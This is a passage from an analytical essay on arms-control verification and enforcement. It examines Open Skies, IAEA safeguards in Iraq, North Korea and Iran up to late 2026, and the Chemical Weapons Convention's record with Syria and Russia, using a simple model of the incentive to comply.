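Open Skies lost its two most important members, the United States and Russia, within about a year of each other, even though crews from rival air forces had flown together more than 1,500 times. The treaty required no member to give up weapons, so there was no forbidden arsenal to hide and little to gain from cheating. If observation produced trust, Open Skies should have been among the most durable treaties.

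The flights may still have done some good. Relations between Russia and NATO might have been worse without them, though there is no way to test this. The United States and Russia also both stayed in the treaty for 18 years, through the wars in Georgia and eastern Ukraine, which is longer than New START was in force.

The flights evidently could not reassure people who had begun to suspect each other for other reasons. A photograph shows where a tank is, but not what its owner means to do with it. Once relations were bad, the two sides fought over the observation itself. American officials took each Russian restriction as evidence of bad faith, and Russia saw the American reply the same way. Open Skies set no limits on weapons, but New START did. Besides the inspections, the two governments shared at least an interest in keeping each other's arsenal from growing, and they went on observing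 New START's limits after the inspectors had stopped coming.

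## The NPT and IAEA safeguards: does detection bring enforcement?

The NPT has been in force since 1970, longer than any of the American-Russian treaties, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Punishing a violator takes more steps than it did under those treaties. When Russia stopped sending New START data, the United States could stop sending its own. When an NPT member breaks its promises, IAEA inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, the board can report to the UN Security Council, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a penalty.

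### The bargain

Those five permanent members are also the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check all its nuclear material. In return, it may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. It also gains from its neighbours' promises, which are probably the largest part of the benefit *b* for many governments. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

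### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The IAEA works much like an auditor. A state reports how much material each plant held at the start of a period, how much came in, how much went out and how much was left. Inspectors check the books and measure samples, then calculate:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

The answer should be zero, but measurements are never perfect, so inspectors have to judge whether a discrepancy is large enough to matter. They compare it with the **significant quantity**, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in production.

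| Material | Significant quantity | How soon inspectors aim to detect its diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Accounting works well for a power reactor, whose fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count, but badly for a big plant that extracts plutonium from dissolved fuel. If such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its yearly balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. With the chance of a false alarm held to 5 per cent, inspectors using the books alone would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a theft only if it came to about 264 kilograms (3.3 times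 the error).

Inspectors therefore also watch the material. They put seals on containers, with unique markings that show whether anyone has opened or replaced a seal, and they install cameras in tamper-resistant housings. Since the 1990s they have also wiped surfaces with cotton cloths and sent the cloths to laboratories, which can measure the enrichment of a single speck of uranium. A plant that has only made reactor fuel should have no specks of weapons-grade uranium on its walls.

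If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the agency's statute requires the board to report the violation to the Security Council. The agency can withhold technical help, but only the Council can order all UN members to impose sanctions.

### Iraq: inspectors in the wrong buildings

During the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, about twice a year. They checked the fuel for its research reactors and accounted for all of it. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter. One method used large magnets to separate uranium atoms by weight. The United States had enriched uranium this way for the Hiroshima bomb and then largely abandoned the method as inefficient, so few people were looking for it. Iraq built a factory for it at Tarmiya, north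 of Baghdad.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to seize the highly enriched fuel that the inspectors were checking and use it to make a single bomb before anyone could stop it. The Gulf War ended both efforts. By June 1991, inspectors had a Security Council mandate to go anywhere. That month, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of a team that was photographing trucks carrying the magnets away.

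Detection failed in Iraq. The IAEA had a good chance of finding diverted reactor fuel but almost no chance of finding a plant that Iraq had not declared. It had the right to request a "special inspection" at an undeclared site, but it did not know which sites to request. The Security Council responded severely after the discovery, but Iraq had just lost a war, so the response is weak evidence of how governments would have treated a violator they had not already defeated.

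The remedy was the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its research on the fuel cycle and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit such places on 24 hours' notice, or on two hours' notice if they are already inspecting the same site. Under these rules, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have entered the neighbouring buildings and swabbed the walls for traces of nuclear material. They would still have needed a tip or a satellite photograph to find Tarmiya. About 140 countries have brought a protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline it.

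### North Korea: caught in the first year

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, when the Soviet Union was offering to sell it power reactors, but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It then told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment in 1990.

The inspectors took samples at the plant where North Korea had separated plutonium and dated them by radioactive decay. Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. There are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of the remaining plutonium-241 after one year, and about 16 after three. A single experiment should have left material of one age. The inspectors found several ages, which meant that North Korea had separated plutonium repeatedly, and the waste did not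 match the plutonium it had shown them. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste.

In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect the two sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded its reactor so quickly that inspectors could no longer work out how much plutonium it had made.

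The United States considered bombing the reactor but feared a war in which North Korean artillery could have hit Seoul, so it negotiated instead. Under a deal signed in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants, and IAEA inspectors lived on site to confirm it. The United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted eight years, so the response to detection did some good. But it also rewarded North Korea for stopping, and a government that expects such a reward has less reason to avoid starting a weapons program.

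In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil deliveries ended. In December North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, covered its cameras and expelled its inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT with one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the required three months in 1993. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) calls this withdrawal illegal because North Korea did not give proper notice. The IAEA's board again referred the case to the Security Council, which again imposed no sanctions. North Korea then separated roughly 25 kilograms of plutonium from fuel that the inspectors had kept under seal, enough for about three bombs by the IAEA's measure. The Council first imposed sanctions in 2006, after North Korea had tested a missile and then a nuclear weapon.

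Inspectors in North Korea had good evidence of cheating within months of arriving, 14 years before its first nuclear test, but the response failed. North Korea also had little wish to keep the deal. The Soviet reactors it joined the treaty to get never came, and it lost much of its protection when Moscow recognised South Korea in 1990. A stiffer penalty might still have changed its mind in 1993, before it had a usable weapon. But China opposed sanctions, and the countries most able to use force had the most to lose from a war.

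### The 2015 deal with Iran

Negotiators drew on both cases when they wrote the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran agreed to hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium in gas form and to enrich it to no more than 3.67 per cent, about the level of reactor fuel. Inspectors measured enrichment continuously with instruments on the pipes at Natanz, the main enrichment plant, and read some of their seals remotely. They also watched Iran's uranium mines and the workshops where it made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so a secret plant would have needed secret supplies of uranium and centrifuges. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol. The Obama administration estimated that under the deal Iran would need a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, up from two or three months.

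The deal also kept a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. If one of the participating governments complained of a serious breach, the Security Council would have 30 days to vote on keeping the sanctions lifted. The complaining government could veto that vote, and the old sanctions would then return automatically. In the compliance condition, the negotiators raised *r*, the chance of a response, as well as *p*, but only for a limited time. The Council's resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), was set to end ten years after the deal's adoption, in October 2025.

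Donald Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments. His main objections were that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. His administration also argued that Iran had lied about its past weapons work, but it could leave without showing that Iran was exceeding the limits. The United States left because its government no longer wanted the deal, not because detection or response had failed.

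For a complying state, the risk of being abandoned matters as much as the benefits it was promised. Let *q* be the chance each year that the other side walks away even though this state has complied. Next year's benefit now depends on the deal surviving, so the weight δ in the compliance condition falls to δ(1 − q):

**g ≤ δ(1 − q)·p·r·b/(1 − δ(1 − q))**

With δ at 0.9, and detection, response and the yearly benefit all set at 1, the expected loss from cheating was 9 when nobody would abandon the deal. If *q* is one in five, δ(1 − *q*) is 0.72 and the loss falls to about 2.6. That is less than the gain of 3 used in the earlier examples, so even perfect inspection no longer deters the state. With that gain, the state does better by cheating once *q* exceeds one in six.

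According to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, Iran complied with the nuclear deal at first and later resumed activities that the deal prohibited. It began doing so openly, announcing most of the steps, and for the first two years inspectors could measure each one. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and shut the inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops. That April it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

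The inspectors kept measuring the uranium itself, so anyone with access to the IAEA's reports could see the stock grow. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), they had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that Iran had by June 2025. The full stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which gives the usual figure of ten bombs at 25 kilograms each. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has made uranium of this grade.

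### A finding, then a war

The IAEA had less success with sites that Iran had not declared. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) describes an investigation, begun in 2018, into uranium traces at several of them. In June 2024 the board voted by 20 to 2, with 12 abstentions, to censure Iran for not cooperating. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

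The board should then have told the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) explains that the board put this off in June, September and November 2025 to give Iran time to change course. On 9 September 2026 it voted to report Iran, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) notes that the board had last done this 20 years earlier, and that Russia and China, which voted against, could veto any action by the Council.

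Israel did not wait for the Council. It began bombing Iran the day after the board's finding in June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The main events since then have been:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The IAEA withdraws its inspectors for their safety |
| July 2025 | Iran passes a law suspending cooperation with the agency |
| September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how inspections could resume; the old UN sanctions return |
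| November 2025 | Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
| February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again and kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei |
| April 2026 | Pakistan helps to arrange a ceasefire |
| June 2026 | Trump and Iran's president sign a memorandum to end the war; fighting resumes two weeks later |
| September 2026 | The board reports Iran to the Security Council |
| November 2026 | Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it is under threat |

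The air strikes were a far heavier penalty than any the Council had imposed on Iran, but they are hard to count as enforcement of the NPT. The board's finding was about old traces at undeclared sites, but the bombs fell mostly on declared plants that inspectors had been visiting. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, and they ended the monitoring. Before June 2025 the IAEA knew to within a few kilograms how much uranium enriched to 60 per cent Iran had. It now believes that more than 200 kilograms are still at one site but has not been able to check.

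Shortly before the first strikes, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Iran might have had to reveal the plant much earlier under a rule that requires states to report a nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it, but it also stopped applying that rule in 2021. The older version of the rule lets a state wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

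In February 2026 the IAEA noticed regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images did not show what was inside the vehicles. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran declined.

### Why Iran keeps inspectors out

Iran blames the attacks for the lost monitoring. In November 2026 its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran has also complained to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. Coe and Vaynman would predict these fears, since an inspector who confirms where the uranium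 is also confirms a target for attack.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling. That month they told the board that there was no technical obstacle to inspecting the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). In October the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

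Iran's explanation is believable for the bombed sites and the tunnels, but it doesn't account for the other restrictions. Of Iran's 22 declared facilities, 13 were not hit in the strikes of June 2025. In the three months to June 2026, inspectors saw only Bushehr, which counts as three of the 13. The others include small research reactors and laboratories in Tehran and Isfahan whose locations have been public for decades. The attacks also can't explain why Iran restricted inspections in 2021. And when the IAEA offered procedures that took Iran's security concerns into account, Iran accepted them in Cairo but cancelled them ten weeks later, on the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against it. A government worried only about secrets would have had no reason to cancel the procedures over a resolution.

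Iran is more likely using access as leverage. *The Peace That Was Not One*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI, describes a dispute over sequence, in which Washington wants inspections and nuclear limits first, while Tehran wants sanctions relief and an end to military pressure first. The memorandum of June 2026 was an attempt to resolve this dispute. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) sets out its terms. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, the United States would end all its sanctions, and the two would negotiate a final deal within 60 days. A week after the signing, Grossi said that inspections would take place, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that there was no plan for access to the bombed sites before a final agreement.

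The 60 days passed without one. In September, the week of the board's vote, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that Iran would not send the uranium abroad under any deal (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

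Even if Iran cooperated, it would find it hard to clear up the doubt. Former officials told Furlong, in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, that success would depend on how much access inspectors got. Suppose inspectors could find only 380 of the 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent in the places they could reach. The other 61 kilograms might be under rubble, or Iran might have hidden them. They would contain about 37 kilograms of uranium-235, more than enough for a bomb.

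Washington, and then Tehran, lost the will to keep the 2015 Iran deal before inspections weakened. Inspectors tracked declared uranium well until the strikes, but monitored everything else less well after 2021. The official response was slow, and the strikes left inspectors knowing less than before.

### Will Iran leave?

Iran has taken several steps towards leaving the NPT but has not given notice. On 28 March 2026, a month into the war, a member of parliament introduced a bill to withdraw from the treaty and repeal the law that put the 2015 deal into effect. The day before, a spokesman for parliament's national-security committee had written that membership "has had no benefit for us", a plain statement that *b* has reached zero. In September lawmakers sent a withdrawal bill to the parliament's Presiding Board, which sets its agenda, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT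 withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Parliament would have to pass the bill, and the Guardian Council, which can veto legislation, would have to approve it. Iran would then have to give the other members three months' notice.

Iran's leaders may well prefer threatening to leave the NPT to actually leaving. While Iran remains a member, it can argue that two nuclear-armed states attacked a country under safeguards, and it can offer inspections in exchange for concessions. Announcing its withdrawal would give up both advantages and might lead to another attack during the notice period. By mid-November, according to Euronews, the US midterm results seemed to have made a new full-scale attack less likely for the time being. That may also have reduced the pressure on Iran to decide.

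### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, like those of 2015 and 2022. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to the members. The United States then tried to save a section on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

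Viet called a third failure to reach consensus "disastrous for this regime", but other evidence suggests that it was less serious. No member left the treaty after the failures of 2015, over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and 2022, over the occupied nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that every legal obligation remained in place, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

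A smaller change to the draft is more relevant to enforcement. The final version dropped its paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. Russia had voted to sanction North Korea after the country's first nuclear test in 2006. Twenty years later, the members could not agree on a sentence about the only country to have left the treaty and built a bomb, even though the sentence would have required nothing of them.

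### Few violators and many members

Defenders of the NPT can argue that these three cases are rare. The treaty has 191 parties by the UN's count. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, calls it one of the most widely adhered-to security treaties and says it has been central to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The IAEA's board has found only six parties, about 3 per cent of those without nuclear weapons, in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran.

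The percentage overstates the treaty's effect. Most members have never had the money, the engineers or the enemies that would make a bomb worth considering, so their gain from cheating, *g*, is close to zero and they would comply without inspectors. If only 30 members were ever seriously tempted, six violators would be one in five. Routine inspection also found few of the violations. Intelligence services uncovered Libya's programme, Israel bombed Syria's secret reactor before the IAEA knew of it, a dissident group exposed Iran's enrichment plant, and inspectors understood the scale of Iraq's programme only after a war. North Korea was the only one of the larger cases detected mainly through the inspectors' own samples.

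Some countries that could easily build a bomb, such as Japan and Germany, rely instead on an American promise to defend them. The promise lowers *g*, because a protected country has less need for its own weapon, and makes punishment more likely, because the protector can threaten to withdraw its protection. South Korea shows both effects. It began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops. Washington then threatened to cut its support, and Seoul gave up a plan to buy a French plant for separating plutonium and ratified the NPT in 1975. In 1988, after a scientist working for the CIA defected from Taiwan, the United States had a research reactor there closed. In both cases an ally curbed a weapons programme, which the Security Council did not do with North Korea.

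The violators fit this explanation fairly well. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria had no nuclear-armed ally committed to fighting for them, and North Korea was losing confidence in its own. But many other countries without such an ally have stayed within the treaty. Brazil and Argentina each had a nuclear programme that worried the other. Their new civilian governments lost interest in the competition in the 1980s. In 1991, after this political change, the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other, which let each government prove the change to the other.

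To show that safeguards deter by themselves, one would need a country that wanted a bomb, had no protector and held back because it expected inspectors to catch it. Such a country would rarely admit this, and statistical studies can only partly separate the treaty's effect from that of alliances or a lack of interest in the bomb. South Korea's conduct in 2004 is some evidence of deterrence. As it brought the Additional Protocol into force, it admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium four years earlier, presumably because it expected inspectors to find out. The amount was tiny, though, and the IAEA board did not report South Korea to the Security Council.

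Iran in 2003 is a more important example. The IAEA and Western governments say that it had an organised weapons programme until that year. Iran halted the programme after the exposure of its enrichment plant brought in inspectors, and American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that it did so mainly because of international pressure. Detection probably helped to stop the work. But the United States had also just invaded neighbouring Iraq over weapons it believed Saddam Hussein was hiding, so Iran's leaders had unusually good reason to fear what would follow if the inspectors found more.

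## The Chemical Weapons Convention: can a treaty last while it is violated?

No state has left the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria remained a member after its air force dropped sarin and chlorine on Syrian towns. Russia is still a member, though other governments accuse it of poisoning its opponents and using banned chemicals in Ukraine. Members also have the right to send inspectors at short notice to any place on another member's territory. No nuclear treaty in force gives its members this right, but members of the Convention have never used it.

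### Declarations and routine inspections

The convention forbids its members to develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. It defines these weapons by their purpose, so any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts, even if it is on none of the convention's lists, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains. Chlorine, which waterworks use to purify drinking water, is not listed, but a barrel of it pushed out of a helicopter is a chemical weapon.

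The lists, called schedules, determine what members must report each year. Schedule 1 contains sarin and other agents with almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals such as phosgene, which plastics makers use in huge quantities, and Schedule 2 contains chemicals that fall between these two groups.

Before the pandemic, OPCW inspectors visited about 240 industrial sites in a typical year. They gave a Schedule 2 plant at least 48 hours' notice and a Schedule 3 plant five days. They compared the equipment and records with the plant's declaration and looked for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. A government that made nerve agents in a declared factory would therefore risk detection. Routine inspections do not cover secret laboratories, just as the IAEA's did not cover Iraq's undeclared enrichment plants.

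### Destroying 72,304 tonnes

Eight countries declared stocks of chemical weapons, totalling 72,304 tonnes according to WFUNA. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. OPCW inspectors stayed at the destruction plants whenever the plants were running. They checked the weapons against the declarations and followed them through to destruction, in person and with cameras and instruments.

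Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017, and the United States did so in July 2023. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) said that this fulfilled one of the convention's main goals. Both countries had missed the final deadline of April 2012. The other members let them continue the work, with extra reporting, because the delays came from costs and safety disputes and nobody seriously thought either country was trying to keep its weapons.

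This is one of the best records of any arms inspectorate, though the two largest owners had less reason to cheat than the size of their stockpiles suggests. Both had nuclear weapons, and their armies had masks and suits that made gas less useful against them. In 1990, before the convention existed, they had already agreed to destroy most of their stocks. Their gain from cheating, *g* in the compliance condition, was therefore already low. Inspectors then let each of them see that the other was destroying its weapons.

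OPCW inspectors still have chemical weapons destruction to observe. Japan is digging up and destroying shells that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War, and the OPCW inspected that work 14 times in 2025, according to its *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026).

### The inspection that nobody has requested

A member that suspects another can ask it for an explanation directly or through the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 governments. If 60 days pass without a satisfactory answer, it can call for a special session of all the members. It can also request a **challenge inspection** at any point, which works as follows:

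1. The member sends its request to the OPCW's director-general. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and needs the votes of 31 of its 41 members to do so.
2. The host learns which site the inspectors want to visit at least 12 hours before they land.
3. Within 12 hours of their landing, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
4. The two sides negotiate over the exact perimeter. The host must let the team in no later than 108 hours after it lands.
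5. The team has up to 84 hours inside, unless the host agrees to more.

Only specially designated inspectors may take part in a challenge inspection, under the rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The host cannot lawfully refuse the visit, but it can use **managed access** to limit what the team sees. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off its computers and let the inspectors choose a sample of rooms to see instead of all of them. It may also insist that the inspectors' instruments report only whether a listed chemical is present. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way.

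Managed access is the most developed attempt in any treaty to resolve the trade-off between transparency and security. It suits chemicals well, because an inspector looking for sarin does not need to know what else is in the sample. But it also helps a host that is violating the treaty. Under the steps above, the host has up to five days between learning which site will be inspected and letting inspectors in, and it can then cover items from view.

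That weakness makes requesting an inspection risky for the accuser. Suppose a government is 90 per cent sure that another is making chemical weapons at a site, and that inspectors would have a 30 per cent chance of finding proof if it is. There is then a 73 per cent chance that they find none. A failed search should lower the accuser's confidence only slightly, to about 86 per cent, but the accused government can announce that inspectors have cleared it.

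The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the site, and it may face an inspection request in return. The United States, which has the most intelligence to act on, weakened its position in 1998 with a law that lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national-security grounds. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never requested an inspection.

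Governments have also found other ways to investigate. In Syria they relied on special missions (Lieber Institute, *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny*, 2026), and the Council had already given inspectors there wider rights than a challenge inspection would have. That explains why no government requested a challenge inspection in Syria. In the other cases, the more likely reason is the risk that inspectors would find nothing. Each year without a request probably makes the first one harder to make, because it would look like an extraordinary accusation.

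### Syria joins and keeps some of its weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The United States prepared to bomb Syria. President Bashar al-Assad's government, under Russian and American pressure, agreed to join the convention and hand over its stockpile to avert the strikes (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026).

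Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Ships carried the chemicals abroad in 2014, and inspectors verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Assad declared the weapons because of the threat of force, and inspectors could not have made him do so.

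The OPCW soon found that Syria's declaration was incomplete. From 2014 it raised 26 questions about gaps and contradictions, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might have kept. Over the next decade it repeatedly told its members that it could not accept the declaration as accurate. The OPCW had detected the violation early, but it did not know where the missing weapons were.

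Meanwhile, helicopters began dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns. A joint UN–OPCW investigation blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and for a sarin attack that killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also blamed the Islamic State group for using mustard gas. Syria and Russia denied that the government had used chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today.

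### Vetoes in New York, votes in The Hague

The UN Security Council decided in 2013 to impose measures on Syria if it broke its promises. Investigators reported that it had, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. Russia then vetoed an extension of the joint investigation, which ended that November.

No state has a veto in the OPCW, so members moved the work of assigning blame there. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to set up a team that could name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. In its first report, in April 2020, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine, in an attack that hit a hospital. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused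 of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, declare the facilities behind the attacks and answer the open questions about its declaration. Twenty-nine members voted for this, one more than the two-thirds majority required. Syria did none of the three. In April 2021 the full membership voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, stresses that Syria remained a member with all its obligations and could still attend meetings. No member had received this penalty before, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

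The penalty came four years after the Ltamenah attacks and seven years after the first chlorine attacks. Attribution has been slow throughout. The OPCW did not circulate the team's fifth report, on an October 2016 attack at Kafr Zeita, until January 2026.

The heavier penalties came from outside the convention. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after Khan Shaykhun. In April 2018 it joined Britain and France in bombing three sites after chlorine killed dozens of people in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. They might have learned something from one, since the OPCW had inspected one of the targets twice in 2017 and found no sign of banned work. But the allies mainly wanted to punish an attack that had already happened,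 and a search for weapons would not have done that.

Investigators have not blamed the Syrian government for any chemical attack after Douma. The bombing may have deterred it. The government also had less need for chemical weapons, because by the summer of 2018 it had retaken the rebel areas around Damascus.

### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and OPCW teams were visiting sites by the following March. Assad had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved in chemical weapons work. By May 2026 its teams had visited over 20 places and interviewed former weapons experts, and Syria had handed over 37 boxes of documents.

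That month, they found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites near the coast and in the centre of the country. Samples from barrels buried elsewhere contained two chemical warfare agents. Some evidence had gone missing, including 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo. Fighting in the region had also forced the inspectors out of Syria for several weeks in the spring.

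In June 2026 Syria's new government amended the country's old declaration to include more facilities and munitions. On 9 July the OPCW Executive Council adopted by consensus a proposal from Qatar, co-sponsored by 66 members, to restore Syria's rights, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

Syria had not met the conditions set in 2021, and Abdulghany points out that 19 of the 26 questions were still open at the end of June. The previous November, however, the members had authorised the Council to restore the rights in view of any progress Syria had made, even if it had not met those conditions. The decision was reasonable, because the OPCW had imposed the penalty for concealment and the new government was opening its sites. It was also political, coming a day after the United States said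 it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

Syria has begun destroying chemical weapons. The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August, and Syria destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW supervision in November, according to *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), a report by the Syrian state news agency.

Assad's government did not disclose these weapons despite eleven years of inspection, two rounds of air strikes and the loss of its vote. Its successor began to disclose them within months. By the test set out earlier, a violator that complies only after a change of government is evidence for the political view.

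### Russia: poisons and tear gas

The accusations against Russia began soon after it finished destroying its declared stock. Novichoks are a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed late in the Cold War and that Russia never declared.

| Event | Accusation | What the OPCW established | What members did in the OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salisbury, England, March 2018 | Russian agents used a Novichok on the former spy Sergei Skripal | Confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical | Added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019 |
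| Siberia, August 2020 | Russia poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok | Found a nerve agent of the Novichok type in his samples | 45 governments asked Russia for an explanation in October 2021 |
| Arctic prison, February 2024 | Russia killed Navalny with epibatidine, a frog toxin | No investigation as of February 2026 | Five governments asked for clarification through the Council in March 2026 |
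| Ukraine, since 2022 | Russian troops use tear gas and choking agents | Found the tear gas CS in samples from the front | Voted Russia off the Council and kept it off |

In the Novichok cases, the OPCW identified the chemical but not who had used it. Britain led the 2021 request, which Meier and Kelle (2021) describe as coming amid a deepening crisis between Russia and the organisation. Outside the OPCW, more than 20 governments expelled about 150 Russian diplomats over Salisbury, and the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions.

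Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced the epibatidine finding in February 2026. Russia called it an "absurd insinuation" and argued that the toxin falls outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. That argument is weak, because a toxin is a toxic chemical and the convention covers any chemical intended as a weapon. The five countries could have turned to the Biological Weapons Convention, which also bans toxins, but it has no inspectors.

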